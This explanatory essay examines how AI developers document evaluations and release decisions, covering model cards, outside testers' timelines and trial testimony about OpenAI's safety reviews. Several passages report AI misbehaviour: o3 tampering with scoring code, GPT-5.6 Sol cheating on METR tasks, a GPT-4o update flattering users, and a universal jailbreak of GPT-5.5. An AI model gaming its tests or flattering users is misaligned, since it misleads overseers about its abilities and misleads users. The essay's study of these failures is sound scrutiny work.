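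How a test is run can matter as much as the score. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's card for o3. On a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 percent, which suggests that o3 was no more capable. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio, the non-profit that created the test, required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only later, but few readers would have guessed that the format could hide the improvement.

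Missing comparisons can have a similar effect. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest.

Astra scored 63 percent on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge if its refusals count as wrong answers, and 90 percent if they count as right ones. OpenAI uses 80 percent as a sign of High capability in biology. It reports both figures and relies on the higher, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. A card with only the lower figure would have shown Astra below the 80 percent threshold.

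Developers also often don't say whether anyone dissented. OpenAI mentions the advisory group's recommendation without saying whether every member agreed with it. They may all have agreed, so a reader can't infer disagreement from the omission. Companies may also reasonably worry that staff will speak less freely if their objections are published. Still, a note that some members had wanted to wait would be among the best evidence that waiting was a real option.

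None of the three passages in the table mentions commercial timing, a rival's launch, a shortage of computing power or a government request. The staff who write the card may not know about these, because their job is to describe a model. When Altman announced in February 2025 that OpenAI would not ship o3 separately, he gave the commercial reason himself, and readers would not have expected it in a card. A government request could also influence a release without appearing in the documentation, especially if officials asked the company to keep it confidential.

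### Models without a card

Developers usually publish a card when they release a model, so a model they abandon usually gets none. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because Anthropic gave that model only to a chosen group.

9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reported in July that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June launch. Google was testing it with partners and planned to launch it "as soon as it's ready". Google DeepMind's index of cards, whose latest entry is from November 5, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, three later Flash models and Gemini 4 Argon, but not Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google may have dropped the model, renamed it or used the work in Gemini 4. The index doesn't show which, and there is no card to check for a reason. The index also has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which outsiders have used but which, according to a footnote, Google released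 only as an experimental model.

This gap biases any study that uses cards as its sample. A developer might test 20 models and find alarming results in five, then shelve three of those five, release the other two with extra safeguards, and release the remaining 15 as planned. A researcher who collected the cards would find 17, and only two would report alarming results, both for released models. The researcher would conclude that alarming results never stop a release, when they stopped three out of five, and that only about one model in eight has them, when the true figure is one in four.

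The same sample can therefore make a developer look more careless than it is and its models look safer than they are. Collecting more cards won't help, since every extra card belongs to a model that somebody decided to release. A better study would list all the models that developers had announced or journalists had reported on, and record what happened to each. It should not assume that every model without a card was withheld because it was dangerous, since some will have been too expensive, too weak or overtaken by the next model.

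### What the studies of documentation measured

Several studies since 2025 have examined the quality of AI documentation, but not all of them covered leading developers' cards. The studies' scores mostly measure how complete a document is.

In a comparison from October 2025, Reed and colleagues checked the chemistry and biology tests in three system cards from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests. The cards were for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers judged separately whether the card met each criterion. All three then settled any disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

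Of the 23 criteria in the main count, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one card, eight of them in full. No card met the other seven. None gave full details of how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, for example, or stated what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. Each company's best-documented test met fewer than 16. OpenAI's met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google's five of 19. The researchers chose three of the most detailed reports, so their results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole reports its tests. All three cards were also published before the standard.

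STREAM comes closer than most checklists to covering the release decision. It has criteria for reporting how long developers had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. A developer could meet both criteria without saying why it released the model when it did.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 0 to 2 on nine components, with 2 for comprehensive reporting. The reports were published between 2023 and early 2025 and include developers' cards and technical papers as well as reports by outside testers such as METR. The average score was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but badly on what access and resources the evaluators had (0.35) and worst on how they were chosen and paid (0.15). Google's four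 documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so the same company can document some models much better than others.

The scores measure only how thorough a report is. A report would earn full marks for review if its authors explained that nobody had reviewed the work and justified that choice. This is a sensible way to score disclosure, but it means a high score is not evidence of a good decision.

A card's account of a threshold can be no clearer than the safety framework that defines it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54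 percent. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules.

Stelling and colleagues scored the written commitments in companies' frameworks but did not test whether the companies kept them. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. If a framework doesn't commit the company to anything definite, readers can't tell whether a later decision followed from it.

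Some figures on unsupported claims in model documentation come from a much wider population than leading developers' cards. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* analysed 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. Mahule judged 38.1 percent of the claims well supported and 20.1 percent unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3 percent well supported and 28.1 percent unsubstantiated. These figures are a useful warning about documentation in general, but they don't measure the share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's claims that lack support.

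*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent survey, presents a tool that tracks published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5 percent of the cases tracked, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between a developer's score and a rival's. Most of the models are not frontier models, and the survey covers test results rather than release decisions.

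Ratings of whole companies are even less directly related to the card. According to Stelling and colleagues, the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses 33 indicators in six domains and covers many practices besides documentation. A good grade may make a company's account more credible in general, but it can't show why the company delayed a particular model.

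The other studies can't show why a release changed either, but that wasn't their purpose. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a close reading of eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, starts from a problem all the studies share, which is that the evidence that matters most to a decision may stay inside the company. Someone scoring the published document can tell that a reason is missing, but not whether a stated reason is the real one.

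### When silence is revealing

A developer may leave out a result because it is bad, and economists have worked out when it is sound to infer this. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sellers who know the quality of their goods may be forced to reveal it, even if no law requires them to. Their argument assumes that a seller may keep quiet but can't lie, for instance because buyers could check.

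Suppose five developers have each tested a model, and the risk scores are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, where a higher score means more danger. Readers know the five scores but not which developer has which. Every developer wants its model to look as safe as possible. If none of them published, readers would assume the average, 50, for each. The developers with 10 and 30 would look better if they published, so they do. The remaining three average 70, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 80, so the developer with 70 publishes, and readers can infer that the one still silent has the 90. If readers instead assume the worst of any silent developer from the start, the outcome is the same but immediate, because every developer with a score below 90 gains by publishing.

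Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this can break down because readers may not know whether a silent seller has any information to reveal. The example could include five more developers whose models have the same range of true risks but haven't been tested. These developers have no results to publish, and as far as anyone knows, their models have an average risk of 50. If the tested developers with 70 and 90 also keep quiet, there are seven silent developers, and their average risk is (70 + 90 + 5 × 50) / 7, or about 59. The developer with 70 now looks safer if it says nothing. The one with 50 still does better by publishing, so the process stops there. Readers who still assumed the worst would be wrong about five of the seven silent developers, since only two of their models, one tested and one untested, have a true risk of 90.

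Someone reading a card that doesn't mention a particular test is in a similar position. The developer may have run the test and disliked the result, or may never have run it. A short list of the tests it ran, even without scores, would make a missing score much more informative. It would also weaken the incentive to skip tests. If readers can't tell whether a developer is hiding a result or has none, a developer that fears a bad result loses little by not testing.

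Even readers who know that a test took place may be wrong to assume the worst about unpublished results. By the logic of Grossman and Milgrom, the dangerous-capability results that Google left out of its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro should have been very bad. When Google published them 12 days later, they contained an early warning about cyberattacks but nothing at a critical level. In the theory, publishing is free and immediate, but Google's results were missing mostly because its card was late.

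Developers also don't always want a low score, because a high score in hacking may attract customers who want a powerful model to defend their networks, even though it worries regulators. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, it admitted that the model was dangerous and also advertised what it could do. Publishing an alarming result is therefore weaker evidence of candour than it seems, though it isn't evidence of insincerity either.

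### Good reasons for withholding

Some information is dangerous to publish. OpenAI did not name the browser or the operating system that Astra broke into, because their makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. OpenAI says its published account of the safeguards summarizes a longer internal report, which includes details that could help attackers. It also withheld its detailed scenarios for biological attacks, but showed them to selected outsiders for comment.

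Secrecy can protect the tests as well. If a developer publishes its questions, later models may learn the answers in training, and the scores will mean less. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required planning or only the recall of facts. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question, with dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. When a company withheld something it considered sensitive, their scoring still counted the item as reported if a third party had vouched for it.

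A reader can judge such a reason by asking whether it fits what was withheld. Security explains why OpenAI would hide the steps of an attack on a browser that people still use, but not why a developer would withhold whether the advisory group agreed or whether anyone proposed a smaller release. A company may have other reasons to keep those private, such as protecting candid advice or its commercial plans, but then it should give those reasons instead of citing security.

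## Checking claims about testing against the testers

Developers can keep their internal debates private, but they rarely test a model alone. Employees who ran the tests sometimes talk to journalists, and outside groups publish their own reports. Readers can use these accounts to check a claim of "extensive testing", which could mean three days of work or six months.

### What to compare

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer gives outside testers: access to the model, information about it, and time. Testers with black-box access can only send requests and read the replies. Grey-box access might also let them see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the model's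 internal workings. Useful information includes what the model was trained on, how its safeguards work and what the developer's own tests found. More time can't fully make up for shallow access, because some hidden flaws hardly ever show in a model's replies.

Testers also need a version of the model whose safeguards suit their question. They can measure what the model is able to do only if it doesn't refuse dangerous requests, but to check whether the public is protected they need the safeguards that customers will get.

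According to Charnock and colleagues, testers who have three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually have to rely on existing tests, without time to design new ones, build tools suited to the model or repeat failed runs. The European Union's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Testing an early version of a model gives the developer time to act on outsiders' results, but the model may change before release. Testing the final version avoids that problem, but the results may come too late for anyone to do much about them. A developer can reduce the trade-off by providing an early version for the long tests and the final one for a short repeat.

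Finally, the results have to reach the people deciding on the release while they can still change their minds. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the access periods that developers and testers have made public since GPT-4. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help and spot-checked it, so it is best used as a guide to the original documents. According to the list, METR received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1, six days before the release. That left OpenAI time to postpone the launch or tighten a safeguard, but probably not to retrain the model.

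### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, said that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush. One of them said "We basically failed at the process" and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

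That "we" suggests the speaker took part in the tests, although the Post didn't describe each source's role. The critics it named were less close to these tests. William Saunders, a research engineer who complained of rushed safety work before launches, had resigned in February. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a different safety team, resigned days after the launch and criticised the company's priorities in general.

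The most detailed account came from a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, who confirmed that the evaluations had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said that a week was sufficient. He said the team had held dry runs and had evaluators in several cities ready to start. He also said that in April he and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", although the launch had been stressful for staff. She said the company would allow more time in future.

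Both sides therefore agree about the week of testing but disagree about whether it was enough. The fallback plan is more informative than either opinion because it describes what OpenAI would have done after a bad result. If the representative's account is right, the tests could have changed which version the public received, but the launch would probably have gone ahead on schedule. Planning a party in advance is consistent with that. The weak point was the time for analysing the results, which the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group would be short.

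OpenAI published its card for GPT-4o in August, nearly three months after the launch. The card describes several phases of red teaming, in which outsiders deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In the last phase, 65 people tested candidates for the final model, using voice mode in the iPhone app. The red teamers had access from early March to late June. This is consistent with the Post's single week, which referred to separate tests under the Preparedness Framework. Some of the red teaming came after the May 13 launch, which fits Held's statement that OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

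### Days for o3, months for GPT-4

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had recently had "just days" to evaluate its newest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, while GPT-4's testers had six months. OpenAI released o3 five days after the Financial Times report.

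The people quoted had seen different things. One, who knew about the ongoing testing of o3, said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important. In the fuller quotation in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, this source called the haste "reckless". Someone familiar with the testing of GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke on the record, pointed out that no law obliged companies to tell the public what their models could do. His remark was not first-hand evidence about o3.

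OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could make a model more dangerous by training it further, for example on specialised biology data, but the sources said it had done so only with older, weaker models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included a result from this kind of check for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee also objected to testing checkpoints instead of the model the public would use.

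OpenAI replied that automating its tests had made them more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that no standard required the further training, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

Automation may allow a shorter schedule to include just as many tests, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and mark the answers. But someone has to think of a danger before anyone can automate a test for it, so automation helps least with discoveries like those GPT-4's testers made after two months. However, those testers were examining an unfamiliar kind of system, and later teams could start with a list of their findings.

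"Six months" is also an imprecise measure. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the release, but miclchen found nothing in the card about how long they had access. OpenAI was also changing the model during those months. Comparing the hours testers worked would be fairer than comparing calendar time, especially if one team had far more people than another.

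### METR on o3

METR made a similar but milder complaint on the record. It published its report on o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released the models. "This evaluation was conducted in a relatively short time", METR wrote, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had used only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), and it expected that more effort could raise the scores.

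In its card for the two models, OpenAI wrote that METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR gave the period as three weeks. The two figures may well be the same, since three working weeks contain 15 days. OpenAI also disclosed that METR had tested earlier checkpoints. (Its web page now gives the card's publication date as March 1, 2024, more than a year before the models came out.)

OpenAI's summary leaves out METR's remark about the short time, but it includes something close to METR's main reservation, that testing a fully trained model lets outsiders give only limited assurances about safety. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because OpenAI reported the number of days and METR added only that it would have liked more.

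The fact that METR had three weeks doesn't prove the people who spoke to the Financial Times wrong either. METR was one of several groups, and others may have had less time, or may have counted only their time with a nearly final model. According to OpenAI, outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch, but the UK AI Security Institute tested "an early version of the safeguards". OpenAI also pooled the results of several checkpoints of each new model in the card's comparison of how safely models respond to images, so a reader can't tell how the last checkpoint did.

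Even in a short time, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1 percent of its attempts at tasks. On a task to make a calculation on a graphics chip run faster, the model successfully tampered with the scoring code in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by changing how the program measured time.

### METR on o1, and the checkpoint problem

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi complained that OpenAI had largely tested something other than the version it released. The card's *Scope of testing* section names two versions, a "near-final" checkpoint and the December 5 release. OpenAI said the later versions were better at following instructions and producing the right format but had the same base model. It judged that the results of its earlier tests for severe risks still applied.

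thezvi had assumed that METR, at least, tested the finished o1. METR corrected this in a public reply. It had tested an earlier checkpoint, it wrote, and neither the released o1 nor o1 pro, a more powerful version, and OpenAI had said as much in the card. The card and the tester agreed, and the critic had guessed wrong.

But the critic had a point about what the tests could show. Formatting matters in METR's tests because they give models long tasks to carry out with tools, and a model that writes a command in the wrong format can fail a task it is otherwise able to do. METR classed many of o1's failures as spurious in roughly this sense, though it warned that the category was broad and included problems that would be hard to fix. One of its researchers estimated from earlier models that a small amount of work could fix about half of the spurious failures. A few days' work had substantially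 improved the performance of o1-preview, the version OpenAI had released in September.

Two checkpoints trained in nearly the same way can still get different scores. OpenAI may have been right that the earlier results carried over, but the similarity of the models isn't enough to show it. Repeating a few of the most sensitive tests on the released version would have been better evidence. There was hardly time for that with o1-preview, which METR received on September 3 and stopped testing on September 9, three days before the launch.

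### How long outsiders had in 2026

Developers and testers have published few figures for 2026. The table also includes some from 2025 for comparison. All its figures come from miclchen's list except OpenAI's count for o3 and the entry for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Outside tester | Reported time | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Earlier checkpoints |
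| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | First checkpoint four weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Not given in the list |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Not given in the list |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One-week window | Not given in the list |
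| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint, with and without safeguards |

All the periods given for 2026 are far shorter than 20 business days. SecureBio's eight days, April 2 to 9, included at most six working days. The figures don't establish a trend, because they cover different testers with different jobs, and a developer may have given other groups more time without saying so.

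Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave the clearest evidence that there was too little time for testing. It received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26, ten days before the release. It then declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time. A reader who knew only that Apollo had reported no serious problem would have wrongly concluded that it had completed an assessment.

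An outside finding came early enough to change GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the testers could not check the repair. After six hours of expert work, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside red teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak for cyberattacks. The institute was unable to verify that version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for the model's safety. That is nearly right, but the red teamers, though chosen by OpenAI, also came from outside the company. The institute's incomplete check is not evidence that the repair failed. The institute was short of time again with GPT-6 Astra in September.

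Some testers have had better access, though not obviously more time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, but it could not get a reliable measurement because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. METR estimates the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate was about 11 hours if it counted attempts to cheat as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and about 71 hours if it discarded them. The 71-hour estimate had a margin of error running from 13 to 11,400 hours.

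METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores from OpenAI, so the outside assessment relied partly on the developer's own results.

METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before it could publish. It understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR accepts no payment for such work, as it states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR's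 published findings therefore deserve a good deal of trust, but its silence on a subject doesn't mean it had no concerns. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began placing some assessors inside their companies, which should at least make it easier to start testing before the final week.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Giving testers more time helps only if the people in charge act on what the testers find. On April 25, 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. Users complained, and on April 28 OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

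OpenAI published its first explanation the next day, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The explanation covered how the model had come to flatter people, but not why the company had released it in that state.

In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI said that its automated evaluations had looked good and that users in its trials seemed to like the new version, but that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured flattery. OpenAI chose to trust the good results over the testers' unease, and called this the wrong decision. It also said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept flattery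 in check.

The first explanation wasn't false, but OpenAI admitted much more in the second. It had reason not to mention the testers' unease, which made the mistake look avoidable, so its admission is fairly strong evidence that they did raise concerns. OpenAI was also describing its decision to release the update, which developers seldom do. It could have held the update back, and some of its own people had given it a reason to.

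In November 2025 the New York Times reported, citing employees, that people who used the new version in trials were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. It also reported that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had found the version too eager to praise users and keep them talking, and had set up an internal chat channel to discuss the flattery. OpenAI had written in May that nobody explicitly flagged flattery during its hands-on testing. Both accounts can be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the employees described a more specific warning than OpenAI had.

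The Times also gave a clearer idea of what the testers' unease was weighed against. "Positive signals from users" could mean that people found the answers helpful or that they used the product more, and the second is more plainly a commercial advantage. A week or two of extra testing might have produced a proper measurement of flattery, but it might also have led to the same unease and the same decision.

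### What a short schedule proves

A short testing schedule makes a reassuring result less reliable. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of having some dangerous ability, and if it does, testers have a 10 percent chance of finding it each day. They would still miss it 59 percent of the time after five days (0.9⁵) and 12 percent after 20 days. If they report nothing after five days, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 50 percent to about 37 percent (0.59 / (0.59 + 1)). If they report nothing after 20 days, it falls to about 11 percent.

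The example is simplified, since real testers find the easy problems first and sometimes raise false alarms. But it shows why testers with three days to examine Claude Opus 4.6 could rule out much less than they could have in a month, however skilled they were. It also shows that OpenAI's argument about automation applies only to the kinds of danger that automated tests can detect. For those, fewer days may be enough if automation raises the chance of a discovery each day.

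A demonstrated failure, by contrast, doesn't become doubtful because someone found it quickly. The UK institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and METR's discovery that o3 tampered with its scores would be no more valid if it had taken six months. More time can still correct a false alarm or show how often a problem occurs, as METR's three estimates for Sol suggest.

Most release changes that developers attribute to safety are based on alarming test results. If a company says it restricted a model because tests showed the model could break into computers, a critic can't refute that by showing that the tests lasted only a week. The short testing period may show that the company hurried or missed other dangers, but the critic would need separate evidence that it restricted the model for another reason, such as a shortage of computing power.

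## Weighing leaks, whistleblowers and sworn testimony

If a company had an unstated reason for changing a release, the evidence usually has to come from someone who works there or used to. Such people talk to journalists, write memos to directors, complain to officials and occasionally testify in court. Their accounts vary a great deal in value, and it helps to ask:

- Was the person present, or did someone else tell them about it?
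- Is there a document from the time?
- Do the sources know of one another, and could they all have heard the story from the same person?
- What does the person stand to gain or lose by speaking?
- Did they speak under oath, and did the other side's lawyers question them?
- How did the developer answer?

No single fact about a source is enough to accept or reject their account. An anonymous source may have attended a meeting that a sworn witness only heard about from colleagues. People with a motive to harm a company may still be telling the truth about it.

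Readers can easily forget to check whether sources are independent. Suppose each of three witnesses has a 20 percent chance of being wrong about an event. If they saw it separately, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If two of them heard about it from the third, that chance is still 20 percent, and more people repeating the story doesn't lower it.

### Murati's evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

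Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft, saying that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich themselves. A jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026. Musk's lawyers used evidence about safety reviews to argue that OpenAI had strayed from its mission and that Altman could not be trusted.

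The most important of this evidence came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, in a video deposition that jurors watched on May 6. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal review body (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, The Verge). Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and confirmed that his account differed from Altman's. She then sent the model to the board as a precaution.

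Murati heard Altman's statement and asked Kwon about it herself, and she spoke under oath. Her testimony is therefore good proof that the two men's accounts differed, but it can't show why. Altman may have lied or misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon may have given Altman and Murati different answers.

Murati now runs a rival AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she could gain from OpenAI's embarrassment. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and she called her criticism "completely management related", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). A witness who mainly wanted to damage OpenAI would probably have made stronger criticisms.

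A 2023 memo also supports Murati's account. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors 52 pages about Altman's conduct before they voted to dismiss him that November. One section, with screenshots from Murati, is headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the safety board). She had therefore told the story before Musk sued and before she had a competing company.

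### How many sources there were

Sutskever and two other former directors, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, also gave evidence against Altman. On the safety board episode, however, they and Murati together count as closer to one witness than four.

*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records OpenAI's lawyer questioning Sutskever about the memo on October 1, 2025. He said he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board. At the time he thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but he now realised he had known it only second-hand. He hadn't thought to speak to several other people the memo named. Sutskever said he had since learned no facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

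In the memo, a senior scientist presented an alleged lie as fact and included screenshots. It became clear that he had taken Murati's word for it only when the other side questioned him. The memo is still a useful record of what she was saying in 2023, but it doesn't independently confirm her account.

McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly said the legal department had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review. She had also received Sutskever's memo. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own concerns. McCauley may have had another source, but she could easily have learned of the episode from Murati through Sutskever.

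Sutskever's interests were mixed. When he gave the deposition, he still had a stake in OpenAI, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little to gain by exaggerating. But in 2023 he wanted the board to dismiss Altman, and he wrote the memo with that in mind. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he confirmed at the trial that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

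### Did the safety board review GPT-4 Turbo?

Reports of the trial seem to disagree about whether GPT-4 Turbo eventually went through the safety board, but much of the disagreement comes from confusing what Altman said about a review with whether one took place.

| Person | What they said | How they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Altman's claim about the legal department was untrue, and she made sure the model went through the board | She spoke to both men and acted on it |
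| Ilya Sutskever | He doesn't know whether the board reviewed the model | Murati told him about the dispute |
| Tasha McCauley | Altman wrongly said that no review was needed | She was a director and received Sutskever's memo |
| Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer | Altman released the model without a review | He was arguing a case, not testifying |

Peters doesn't name the model in Murati's account, but Sutskever's deposition connects the same dispute, with the same people, to GPT-4 Turbo. Molo put his version of events to David Schizer, a non-profit law expert paid by Musk's side. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Schizer's task was to say what the facts would mean if Molo proved them. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is an opinion about a hypothetical case, so it adds nothing to the evidence that OpenAI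 skipped the review.

The only person who spoke from direct knowledge said that the board did review the model. It probably did, although a dated record of the review would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

Press reports of testimony can also introduce errors, so a transcript, where one exists, is a better source than a summary. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, McCauley said that Altman's wrong statement about the legal department concerned a review before GPT-4 Turbo's launch in India. No other account connects that dispute with India, but a separate complaint about the earlier GPT-4 did involve India, so McCauley or the reporter may have merged the two. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives. Khaleej Times reports that she said this of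 Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony much better.

### Toner and Campbell on safety reviews

The complaint about GPT-4 came from Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. She testified that people in India had used GPT-4 through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, before the safety board had reviewed it. Molo also asked Schizer about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without going through OpenAI's review. If this was a limited test, it was a smaller breach than a general launch. Microsoft was at least partly responsible, so the incident is weaker evidence about OpenAI's conduct than the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.

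Campbell told jurors that OpenAI had become more focused on products and had disbanded both of its long-term safety teams. About half of her team left instead of taking other jobs at the company.

Under cross-examination, she accepted that commercial AI products need a great deal of computing power, like that OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft, but said the mission did not necessarily need it. She also conceded that Musk's own AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She had signed the 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return, she explained, because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

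These concessions make Campbell more believable because she made them even though they hurt the side that had called her. They are awkward for Musk's claim to be the defender of safety, but they are irrelevant to whether Bing used GPT-4 too early.

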